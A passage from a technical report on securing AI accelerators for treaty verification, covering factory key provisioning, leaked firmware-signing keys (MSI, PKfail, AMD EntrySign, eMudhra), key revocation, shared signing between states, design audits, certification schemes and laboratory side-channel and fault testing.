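2. The factory writes the secret into the fuses. It also writes the public keys, or hashes of them, that the chip will use to check firmware and licences.
3. The chip derives its device key and sends out the public half, and the vendor's signing machine issues a certificate for it.
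4. The factory records the chip's serial number, public key, certificate, stepping and fuse settings.
5. A tester restarts the chip in its final life-cycle state and checks that it received what it should.

The choice in step 1 matters most. If the factory makes the secret, it can use a well-tested random number generator, but an employee or the local government could keep a copy. The factory might also put the same secret in several chips, as happened with some Estonian identity cards. A chip that makes its own secret avoids both problems if its random number generator is sound, so generating the secret on the chip is the better choice for a treaty.

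Caliptra's designers list a malicious manufacturer among their threats. They scramble the fuse value with a key built into the logic of every chip of the same design, so a factory worker who sees only the fuse value doesn't learn the real secret. But the specification leaves factory security out of scope, and even a full review of the open-source design would not show who had access to the provisioning machines.

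In step 5, the tester can't read the secret back, because a good design provides no way to. Instead, the tester can send the chip a nonce and check the signed reply against the recorded public key. It should repeat this check after several restarts, at high and low voltage and temperature, because a badly programmed fuse might sometimes read as 0 and sometimes as 1. The chip would then derive a different device key, and an honest owner would be wrongly locked out.

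The tester should also try loading firmware signed with each production key, which the chip should accept, and firmware signed with a test key, which the chip should refuse. OpenTitan stores a hash of all its firmware-checking keys, and the boot ROM verifies that hash before using any of them. This check detects keys that changed after programming, but it would not detect a wrong key that the factory had programmed with a matching hash.

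Good factory records can also limit the damage from a stolen certificate-signing key. If the vendor gives the verifying state a list of every chip's public key at shipment, the state can reject any chip whose key isn't on the list, even if its certificate has a valid signature. At 100 bytes per key, a list for 4 million accelerators would be only 400 megabytes.

A treaty body might also issue its own certificates after delivery. The programme for an October conference lists a talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a way for data-centre operators to do this (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The chip generates a new key and cryptographically ties its certificate request to its existing identity. The treaty body would no longer need the vendor's certificate for everyday checks, but it would still have to trust the chip's existing identity once, at enrolment.

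### The keys stolen from MSI

Intel Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware before it runs. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes a chain of checks that starts with a hash of the PC maker's public root key, stored in fuses. The matching private key signs a file containing the hash of a second public key. That key's private half signs a file containing the hash of the first block of firmware. Anyone who has both private keys can therefore sign altered firmware that passes every check.

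In spring 2023, an extortion group demanded $4 million from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, and later began publishing the data it had stolen, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) report in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the data included four Boot Guard private keys that affected 116 MSI devices. Binarly's 2023 analysis put the number of affected products at 166.

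The thieves also published an Intel debug key, which Binarly found on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. The key can sign tokens that unlock some debug access to a PC over USB. Binarly suspects that it was left over from pre-production work.

Binarly found no sign that the intruders had put malicious code into MSI's firmware. But MSI could not easily replace its root keys, because their hashes were in the fuses of PCs it had already sold. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were still finding new firmware releases that depended on leaked Boot Guard keys.

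Other companies have lost keys without extortion. In 2022 someone posted five Boot Guard private keys on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The leak affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 Binarly found two more keys in a firmware update package for Clevo devices, so anyone who downloaded the package also received the keys.

The usual defence is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. Intruders who copied every file on the vendor's network would not get a key that existed only in an HSM. But they might still get the HSM to sign their own firmware, so the vendor also has to control who can request a signature.

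### Test keys in finished products

AMI supplies firmware to PC makers. Binarly (2024) found that hundreds of devices used AMI's test keys as their Platform Key, the master key for Secure Boot. AMI had probably supplied these keys as examples for each maker to replace, since their certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products. Candid.Technology reports that the first affected firmware came out in May 2012 and the latest in June 2024, and that more than 10% of the firmware images Binarly scanned used an untrusted key. The private half of one test key had leaked on GitHub, in 2022 according to TechSpot and in 2023 according to Matrosov and Pagani. An attacker with that key and access to an affected PC could run malicious code before the operating system started.

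This was easier to repair than the MSI leak because owners can replace a Platform Key. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommended firmware updates and pointed to a key-replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners. By the time they published in May, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices released in 2025.

A test key in fuses would be much worse. Matrosov and Pagani found a "DO NOT TRUST" key on some Supermicro servers, where it is used to verify the remote-management chip's firmware. They suspect that the public half is in that chip's one-time-programmable memory. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that the company protected it as well as its production keys, but Matrosov and Pagani doubt the second claim. Months later, the latest firmware still used the key.

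OpenTitan reserves one of its four key slots for a test key, which production chips ignore. But if the factory wrote a test key into one of the other three slots and labelled it a production key, the chip would accept test firmware until someone revoked that slot.

### A shared secret in AMD processors

Google's researchers found a way to make AMD processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed, without stealing AMD's signing key. The processor checks a patch by hashing the public key that comes with it, to confirm that the key is AMD's, and hashing the patch itself. AMD used CMAC for both hashes, a function designed for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the secret key can construct a different input with the same hash.

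Every processor needed the same CMAC key to check the same patches, so an attacker had to extract it from only one. According to Google, quoted by the security researcher Solar Designer (2025) in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST standard. The key from an old Zen 1 processor still worked on Zen 4, three generations later. The researchers used it to forge public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's.

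Solar Designer argued in another message that the choice of key hardly mattered. Google apparently had the key before recognising it as NIST's example, so any other fixed key would have failed too. That seems right, but a reviewer who saw the example key in AMD's code could have easily identified it by searching the web, and would then have had good reason to look closely at the rest of the design.

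As a general rule, no chip should contain a secret whose loss would compromise other chips. Game consoles contain such secrets. At the turn of 2026, someone allegedly leaked the keys in the PlayStation 5's boot ROM, which may help people decrypt and study its bootloader. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, Sony can change the keys only in chips it has yet to make.

AMD could repair its processors because a separate security processor on the same chip can replace the faulty check before the main cores load any microcode. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent fixes for most of its server processors to computer makers in mid-December. Asus, a PC maker, mentioned the fix on a download page in January, before Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. AMD added its newest server processors to the list of affected products only in April.

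More than a year after the announcement, the repair was still incomplete. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published in April, explains that each computer needs new motherboard firmware from its manufacturer. Without it, a computer can't load AMD microcode newer than an October 2025 release, so it also misses later fixes for other flaws. AMD lets customers confirm the repair through attestation.

### A key ceremony that went wrong

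A key ceremony is a scripted event at which a company creates an important signing key, often in front of witnesses. On 30 April 2025, the Indian company eMudhra held one to create keys for issuing website certificates. It planned to send copies to data centres in the United States and Europe, so it approved a change to the usual script. According to the company's account, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), its hardware security module (HSM) created sound keys, and the script then encrypted each one, decrypted it and loaded it back to rehearse the transfer. For reasons eMudhra was still investigating, the keys that came back were different and extremely weak. They had the same labels as the originals, so the staff used them by mistake.

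Anyone could calculate the eight private keys from the public certificates, and one of the keys was the number four. An attacker with any of the keys could have impersonated any website to software that trusted it. Nobody reported the problem until 17 October 2026, almost 18 months later. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports that eMudhra found no evidence of misuse and is leaving the global market for website certificates.

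So neither an HSM nor a ceremony is enough. The participants could have caught this error in minutes by writing down a hash of each public key when the HSM created it, then comparing it with a hash of the key in the finished certificate. Two states sharing a signing key would have much the same reason to move copies between countries as eMudhra did. They should avoid moving copies, and if anyone needs to change the script during the ceremony, they should abandon it and start again.

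### Why it is hard to revoke a key

Revoking eMudhra's certificates was quick where one organisation controlled the checking. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Firefox and Chrome blocked them on the day of the report, Apple the next Monday and Microsoft a day later. Other software ignores revocation lists and could not block them until it was updated. A verifying state would have the same control over device certificates as the browser makers, because its own computers check them. Firmware and licence keys are much harder to revoke, because the chip does the checking and its owner controls what reaches it.

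The chip also needs a spare key to switch to. OpenTitan has three slots for production keys. A slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked but never back, and the factory locks the slots before shipment so that nobody can add a key later. The vendor can therefore revoke at most two keys and still have a working chip. Each slot holds two public keys for different signature methods and takes 108 bytes, so ten more slots would need about a kilobyte, which seems small for a large accelerator. But MSI lost four Boot Guard keys in one theft, so spare keys help only if the vendor stores their private halves separately.

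Using more keys across the fleet also limits the damage from a stolen key. Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. Lenovo has more keys to track, but the theft of one would affect fewer of its PCs.

Old signed firmware is a problem even when nobody steals a key. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) reported 11 vulnerable bootloaders that Microsoft had signed. The signing certificate had expired, but most PCs would still run the bootloaders because nobody had explicitly revoked them, according to SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026). In October, The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) described attackers using unrevoked programs of this kind on Central Asian diplomatic networks,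 where the PCs had their security updates but not the revocations.

An accelerator vendor can block old firmware versions by raising the minimum version number in the chip's fuses, but it has to deliver the replacement first. A chip that loses its old key or firmware before it has the new one may not start again.

Some chips would miss the update because they were in storage or on isolated networks, or because their owners did not want to install it. If 1% of 4 million accelerators missed it, 40,000 would still accept the stolen key, enough for two and a half clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3. The verifying state should set a deadline for chips to prove that they have revoked the key, and stop trusting any that miss it.

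### Signing keys that two states share

A treaty makes these problems worse, since a single state with the firmware-signing key could secretly approve a back door. The flexHEG proposal would require signatures from *k* of *n* parties. One way to do this is threshold signing, which splits one private key *s* into shares. For two of three parties, an elliptic-curve key could lie on a random line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* mod *q*

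Here *a* is a random number and *q* is a fixed prime. The parties receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two points determine the line, and therefore *s* = *f*(0), while one point is consistent with every possible *s*. If *k* parties are needed to sign, the line becomes a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The parties never need to reconstruct *s*, because each can use its share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into a full signature that the chip can check in the usual way.

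Alternatively, each state can keep its own complete key, and the chip can require both signatures. This takes more fuse space, and the designers have to build it into the boot ROM before tape-out. But each state can create and guard its key by its own methods, and the cryptography is simpler to audit. It also suits newer signature methods such as the hash-based SLH-DSA, which OpenTitan supports to withstand quantum computers, because hash-based keys are much harder to split than elliptic-curve keys. Two separate signatures are probably the better choice for a new chip, while threshold signing is more useful for chips already on sale that can check only one signature.

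If both states must sign each update, either could refuse to sign an urgent security fix. Adding a neutral third party and requiring any two of the three signatures would prevent a deadlock, but the third party could help one state act against the other. The states also need to agree on who can revoke a key, because a state that could do so alone might be able to shut down its rival's data centres.

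### What the defences cost in time

The times below are rough estimates for a vendor that already has experienced security staff.

| Defence | Preparation | Time after that |
|---|---|---|
| HSMs at the vendor and factory | One to three months to install and review | Seconds per signature |
| Witnessed key ceremony | One to two months to write, check and rehearse the script | One or two days per ceremony |
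| Signing by two states | Six to 12 months, mostly to agree on rules | Days or weeks per firmware release, while both states review it |
| Separate test and production keys | About a week | Minutes per chip in a sample from each batch |
| Rehearsed key rotation | Two to four weeks on sample chips | A few days each year |

In a rotation rehearsal, engineers install firmware signed with the spare key, revoke the old key, cut the power at vulnerable points in the process, and confirm that the chip rejects everything signed with the old key. Revocation is permanent, so an OpenTitan chip could be used for only two rehearsals.

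Most of this work can happen while the factory makes the first silicon and engineers validate it. But the number of key slots and the two-signature rule have to be final before tape-out, and the production keys have to exist before the factory provisions the first chip for sale. A programme that starts on time might therefore lose only a few weeks, unless the states take longer to agree.

### What a rushed programme puts off

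None of the cases above proves that haste caused the failure. Criminals stole MSI's keys, and test keys stayed in PCs for 12 years, far longer than any one product deadline. But a team that is behind schedule has an obvious reason to keep using its test keys a little longer, because they already work and customers see no difference in the chip. It can also postpone work that matters only if a key leaks.

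| Step put off | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Production key ceremony | Keys in the fuses that match no ceremony record, or chips provisioned before the ceremony took place |
| Moving signing keys into HSMs | More signed firmware releases than entries in the HSM's log |
| Creating spare keys | Blank slots in locked chips, or all the private keys in one HSM |
| Rotation rehearsal | No sample chips with a revoked key |
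| Rollback protection | A minimum firmware version still at zero after the vendor has fixed a security flaw |
| Checking the factory's records | Counts of chips and certificates that don't match |

The auditor should read the public keys from chips chosen at random, because the vendor's design documents may describe keys that the factory never installed. The auditor should also compare the number of certificates issued with the number of chips shipped or scrapped. Suppose a factory shipped 100,000 accelerators and scrapped 2,000, but the vendor issued 105,000 certificates. Repeated provisioning attempts on faulty chips might account for the other 3,000. If they don't, someone could load those certificates and their private keys onto ordinary computers in an approved data centre. The computers could then answer the location checks for 3,000 accelerators that are somewhere else.

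## Commissioning an independent audit and certification

A factory can provision every chip correctly and still ship a faulty design. If the vendor's engineers miss a logic error in the licence check, for example, every chip will have it. Vendors therefore hire outside reviewers to read the design and look for ways around it. Some also apply for a formal certificate.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers begin with a threat model, which sets out what the chip has to protect, who might attack it and what access they would have. For a governance feature, it has to treat the chip's owner as a possible attacker, so an existing product's threat model may not be enough. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine. That threat model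 covers an operator who controls the host computer, but not one who opens the chip's package.

| Material | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | To decide which flaws matter |
| Specification | To tell a mistake from intended behaviour |
| RTL | To find hidden registers, test circuits and paths around the licence check |
| Source code of the boot ROM and firmware, with the tools to compile it | To trace every path to an accepted licence, and confirm that the chips run the code they read |
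| Sample chips, some with debug access open | To check whether a suspected flaw works in practice |

Keysight, which does such reviews, asks for most of these items. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) also lists circuit schematics and access to the product's engineers. The reviewers write a report that describes each flaw and recommends a fix, then retest the product after the vendor makes its changes.

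### What 30 person-days found in Caliptra

In 2023 Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review version 0.9 of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot ROM and firmware between 16 August and 14 September. The review produced 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Caliptra's developers fixed 25 and accepted the risk of the remaining one, an informational finding.

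One of the high-risk flaws was in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and its code left a brief gap between checking that the circuit was free and taking control of it. Another part of the chip could use that gap to make Caliptra verify a genuine firmware image and then run a malicious one. The owner of an accelerator with this flaw might have been able to run firmware with no licence check. The vendor would have needed a respin to fix the flaw after manufacture.

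The October retest turned up a new medium-risk issue. Some code meant to resist fault injection looked sound in the source, but the compiled version lacked a necessary delay. Reviewers therefore need to examine the compiled code as well.

The consultants did not have time to review everything. Caliptra's firmware contained hundreds of blocks in which its programmers had bypassed some of the programming language's safety checks, and the consultants concentrated on those an attacker could most easily reach. They consulted the RTL but did not formally review it. They recommended adding hardware defences against fault injection, because software can only make such attacks less likely to succeed.

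At an assumed $3,000 per person-day, the 30-person-day review would have cost $90,000, while the masks for a full respin can cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Reviews by a large customer

Google has reviewed Intel's and AMD's processors before relying on them in its own data centres. One review covered Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company running it. TDX resembles a governance feature because its designers treat the machine's operator as a possible attacker.

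*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a nine-month review of the first version of TDX. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack, confirmed ten security problems and prompted five further improvements. The worst flaw could have let untrusted code run in the privileged mode that sets up TDX. Intel fixed the problems before the production release.

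However, Google's team had no test machines, hardware designs or microcode. Intel also withheld the source code of MCHECK, which checks that the machine's settings are secure before TDX starts. The reviewers acknowledged that they had to take some of the system on trust. A cloud company may accept this from a long-standing supplier, but a rival state probably would not.

In 2025, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed TDX version 1.5, which had 34,862 more lines of code. The review took five months, according to CRN's *Intel*. Their paper, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (2026), describes one flaw that let the operator fully compromise a protected virtual machine and four that could leak the TDX module's confidential memory. All five were in code Intel had already released. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses,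 bugs and possible improvements. Microsoft had found several other vulnerabilities in an earlier review of version 1.5.

The second Google team had a test machine and used AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two conventional code-analysis programs found little. AI models have improved greatly since then, so future teams should be able to read source code much faster. But faster reading does not help with code the vendor withholds, and MCHECK's source was still unavailable.

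Forshaw (2022) announced a similar review of the security processor in AMD's third-generation EPYC server chips. SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, depends on this processor. Google and AMD worked on the review for several months, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* reports 19 vulnerabilities, which AMD mitigated. But in August 2024, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed three more firmware vulnerabilities affecting SEV-SNP on the same generation of chips. A careful review removes many flaws, but the verifying state should expect more to appear while the chips are in use.

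### Reviewing GPUs from the outside

Gu and colleagues had to study confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 without the firmware's source code or a full specification. They worked out how it operates from patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the computer and the GPU.

The researchers read all 4.2 million register locations in one range that the host computer can reach. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving those accessible was safe. They also examined six routes that data takes between the processor and the GPU, and found weaknesses in five, some of them minor. They could not assess the sixth, which carries work from CUDA, Nvidia's main programming system, because much of that software is closed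 source. CENSUS, a security company that tested confidential GPUs in the cloud, found that outsiders could not verify the firmware that the GPUs' security depends on.

A governance audit should include the verifying state's own software, because a sound chip is not enough if the software that checks it is faulty. WhatsApp uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs to run AI features on private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing this service in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that the service could not verify that an attestation was fresh. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the service at first made no security checks on the GPUs. If a verifying state's software could not tell whether an attestation was fresh, the state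 could accept an old report from a chip that has since moved.

| Subject | Reviewers | Time | What they had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 0.9 | Two consultants, 30 person-days | Four weeks, plus retest | Source code and RTL | 26 findings, two high-risk |
| AMD security processor | Google and AMD teams | Several months | Source code | 19 vulnerabilities |
| Intel TDX 1.0 | Five named reviewers | Nine months | Most source code, no test machines | Ten confirmed problems |
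| Intel TDX 1.5 | Five named reviewers | Five months | Most source code and a test machine | Five vulnerabilities, 35 lesser points |
| Nvidia H100 | Eight researchers | Not published | The chip, patents and open-source drivers | Weaknesses on five data routes, one route unknown |
| WhatsApp service | Six consultants, 60 person-days | Four weeks, plus retest | Design, infrastructure and code | 28 issues, eight high-severity |

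The counts are not comparable because the teams counted different things, but the times are more useful. A self-contained licence block with its own small firmware is closest to Caliptra, where review, fixes and retest took two months. A feature that depends on the accelerator's main firmware, memory and drivers is more like TDX, so five to nine months is more realistic.

### What a certificate covers

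FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. An accredited laboratory tests the module's algorithms, key handling, self-tests and physical protection, and government reviewers then check the laboratory's work. A certificate would be useful evidence that an accelerator signs its reports correctly, but it would not show whether the chip can be tricked into accepting an expired licence.

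Common Criteria is an international scheme that can cover almost any security product. The vendor writes a security target, a document listing the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a government body issues the certificate. If the vendor leaves the licence check out of the security target, the chip can earn a certificate without anyone examining that check. The verifying state should read the security target before relying on the certificate.

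The third scheme is S.A.F.E., from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware. It began in 2023, and the Caliptra audit was part of it. Kondziela and colleagues describe three levels of review. Scope 1 looks for flaws in a component, Scope 2 also covers how components interact, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. A governance feature needs all three because the chip's owner has physical access to it.

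A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result, although Keysight says that a device becomes an "approved product" once OCP has its report. Buyers should therefore read the report itself. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* explains that the short public version identifies the exact firmware by its hash and gives a score for each finding. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes S.O.L.I.D., a companion set of specific requirements that reviewers can check a product against.

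| Scheme | Planning for the wait | After a change to the chip or firmware |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Laboratory testing, then a government queue | The certificate covers only the listed versions |
| Common Criteria | Laboratory evaluation, then a government decision | Maintenance for minor changes, a new evaluation for larger ones |
| S.A.F.E. | No government decision to wait for; Caliptra's review took four weeks, plus fixes and a retest | Reviewers examine the differences and publish a new report |

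Waiting times for the two government schemes depend on the product and the queue, so a vendor should ask the laboratory how long similar chips have recently taken. Otherwise, if a law requires a certificate by a fixed date, the vendor may be left waiting for officials who are not bound by that deadline.

Certification can also discourage urgent repairs. After fixing the leftover-data flaw in the YubiKey FIPS, Yubico had to get the firmware certified again. If a treaty accepted only certified firmware, owners would have to keep running a version with a known flaw until the fix was certified. The treaty should let both states approve an emergency fix for a limited period, perhaps 90 days, while reviewers examine it.

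### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the cryptographic library in Infineon's security chips had leaked information about private keys for 14 years. In that time the chips passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and went through nearly 30 certificate maintenances. Most of the evaluations were at the highest of five levels for resistance to attack, and those for Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules were one level lower.

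The leak was in the ECDSA signature method. A chip signs a message by calculating

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *d* is the private key, *k* is a secret number that must be new for each signature, *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is a public number derived from *k*, and *N* is a fixed public number. As with the YubiKey FIPS flaw, an attacker who learns enough about *k* can calculate *d*. Infineon's software calculated *k*<sup>−1</sup> with Euclid's algorithm, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to hide it.

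Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, wanted to study the YubiKey 5, which contains an Infineon chip. The YubiKey does not let users choose or see their private keys, so he practised on a cheap smart card with a similar chip and keys he could set himself. He recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed. He found no weakness in the main part of the calculation, but then noticed that the duration of an operation near the end varied.

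The project lasted two years, with long pauses. Roche did much of the early work in 2022 and gave up in summer 2023, after his first attack failed. He resumed work in early 2024, broke the smart card on 21 March and the YubiKey on 5 April, and told the companies on 19 April.

Once developed, the attack needs a few minutes of measurements on an opened device for each key. The analysis took Roche about 24 hours, and he expects better software could reduce that to under an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added €30,000, but thinks a cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory.

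Infineon had a working patch by 26 July, but most affected chips can't receive it. On 6 May, Yubico released firmware that uses its own cryptographic library, a switch it had already planned, but customers can't update YubiKeys they already own. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test. He declined because the repair would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the job to a Common Criteria laboratory, which would have the code.

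For 14 years, the evaluators had better access than the person who eventually found the flaw. If 80 independent evaluations had each had a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.9<sup>80</sup>, or about 0.02%. But the evaluations were almost certainly not independent. Many covered the same library or new versions of the same chip, and later evaluators may have relied on earlier results. The evaluators may also have shared a mistaken belief. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that describes this form of Euclid's algorithm as safe because nobody had published an attack on it.

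A defender of certification could reply that it sets a minimum standard. Evaluators check for known attacks, and an unevaluated chip might have had flaws that were much easier to exploit. The attack also requires physical access, skill and costly equipment. NinjaLab itself advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, because the keys still protect against phishing, a far more common threat.

Certification is reasonable as a floor, and a certificate is better evidence than a vendor's assurance. But the need for physical access protects a governance feature much less, because the owner has the chip and can measure it for as long as they like. The basic equipment costs less than one $30,000 H100 and can be reused on any number of chips. If an accelerator had the same flaw and each set of measurements took ten minutes, one team working around the clock could measure 2,000 chips in two weeks.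 A large accelerator might be harder to measure than a small security chip, but its designers shouldn't depend on that. The verifying state should treat a certificate as a minimum and commission its own review as well.

### Writing the audit contract

Under a deadline, the vendor will be tempted to keep changing the design during the audit. NCC Group reviewed a Caliptra release with 31 August in its name, a date about halfway through the assessment. That was manageable for two consultants with access to public code, but two states need to agree on exactly what the auditors approved. The contract should set one freeze for the RTL and boot ROM, well before tape-out, and another for the production firmware. Semiconductor Engineering's article recommends a review at about version 0.8, while problems can still be fixed. If the vendor changes anything after a freeze, the auditors should see every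 difference and decide what to review again.

The contract must also reserve time for fixes and a retest. Caliptra's developers finished both within a month of the main review, but other projects take longer. Trail of Bits finished its main review of the WhatsApp service on 28 February 2025, delivered its first full report on 13 June and completed the final version on 26 August. A vendor that schedules only the four weeks of review may have to launch late or with unverified fixes.

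Each state should choose its own team, and the teams should work separately before they compare results. If the first team finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, the second finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The estimated total is 30, and they have found 25, so about five remain. If only three were in common, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still to find, and the states should order another review. The method assumes that the teams' chances of finding each flaw are independent. EUCLEAK suggests that both teams may miss the same kinds of flaw, in which case the estimate will be too low.

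S.A.F.E. lets the vendor decide whether to publish a report, so a missing report could mean that nobody reviewed the product or that the results were bad. A governance contract should require the auditors to send the full report to the vendor and both states at the same time. The auditors should publish a shorter version once the vendor has fixed the flaws, or after a set period if it hasn't. The published version should list what the auditors were not allowed to see, as Google's TDX reviewers did with MCHECK.

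Finally, the auditors need the right to refuse approval. Under S.A.F.E., they can withhold the short report if the vendor has not supplied enough information. The contract should also let them refuse if flaws remain unresolved or they had too little time, and guarantee them the same fee whatever they conclude. It should also specify that, after a refusal, the vendor could still sell the chips where the law allows, but both states would treat them as lacking a governance feature until the auditors approved them.

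## Attacking and inspecting the finished chip

The finished chip, which its owner will attack, has weaknesses that auditors can't see in the design files. RTL doesn't specify how much current a circuit draws, so a signing circuit with correct RTL can still leak its key through its power use or emissions. Roche found the EUCLEAK flaw by measuring a chip's emissions, after evaluators with the source code had missed it for years.

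Firmware developers assume that the processor will carry out every instruction. An attacker who disturbs the chip at the right moment can make it skip one, such as the instruction that rejects a bad signature. Someone at the factory could also alter the design before manufacture, so the chips no longer match the files the auditors approved. Simulation before tape-out can predict only some leaks and faults, and it can't show what the factory built.

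### How a laboratory attacks a chip

Evaluators first mill and etch away part of the package to expose the silicon while keeping the chip working. They then look for the circuits most worth attacking, for example by photographing the faint light that transistors give off as they switch.

To measure leakage, they record the chip's power use or emissions while it repeats a calculation. They make one set of recordings, called traces, with the same input every time and another with random inputs. For each moment in the calculation, they compare the two averages:

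*t* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>²/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>²/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *m* is the average of a set, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of traces in it. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak, because such values very rarely occur by chance. Some leaks are too slight or too indirect to reveal a key, so the evaluators also try to recover the key.

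The number of traces limits what side-channel testing can find. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) explains that most side-channel attacks on AES, a common encryption method, use hundreds of thousands or millions of traces. At 100 traces a second, collecting a million takes just under three hours. A leak one-tenth as strong needs 100 times as many traces, which would take nearly 12 days. A clean result therefore means only that any leak is too weak to show up in the number of traces collected, and the chip's owner could keep measuring for months.

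In a fault campaign, evaluators disturb the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or a laser. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, and a few may cause an error that an attacker could use. The evaluators have to vary the place, timing and strength of the disturbance. If they tried 10,000 places, 1,000 moments and ten strengths, they would need 100 million attempts, or 116 days at ten a second. Knowing which 1% of the chip to attack would cut this to a little over a day, so the vendor can save the laboratory time by sharing the layout.

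The developers then fix the flaws, and the evaluators repeat the tests. The evaluators can retest a firmware fix as soon as it is ready, but they have to wait for a new stepping to test a change to the circuit. They should also retest nearby circuits, since a new layout can leak in new places.

### Fraunhofer's tests of OpenTitan

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC ran a campaign of this kind on OpenTitan, testing engineering samples and production chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes separate stages for the processor, the memory and the cryptographic circuits. In every stage, the evaluators assumed an attacker with physical access and advanced equipment. They exposed the silicon in their own laboratory, and lowRISC, the non-profit that manages OpenTitan, supplied expertise and special test firmware.

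According to a 2026 announcement from Fraunhofer AISEC, the work led to "several hardening measures" that will benefit future tape-outs. Physical testing evidently helped improve the design even though anyone could already inspect it. But the institute's public account does not give the length of the campaign or the number and severity of its findings. It also doesn't make clear which improvements are already in the production chips, so it is little help in estimating how long such a campaign takes or how hard the chips now in Chromebooks are to break.

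The laboratory site is certified at the highest Common Criteria level, but the certificate covers the site's procedures, not OpenTitan. A sceptical state would get more use from the project's published tools for side-channel and fault tests, which it can run on chips it has bought itself. It would want to run its own tests because Fraunhofer worked with the chip's designers and has joined the project as a testing partner.

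### Raspberry Pi's public challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, has published far more about attacks on one of its chips, the RP2350. This microcontroller costs about a dollar and has secure boot and circuits that detect voltage disturbances. Before launch, the company had two outside specialists, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, test the chip's security features, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*.

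On 8 August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from a locked RP2350 chip. Nobody succeeded in the month allowed. The revised rules in the company's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December. The engineer Aedan Cullen presented the first public break in late December, less than five months after the challenge opened, in *Hacking the RP2350*, a talk at the hackers' congress 38C3.

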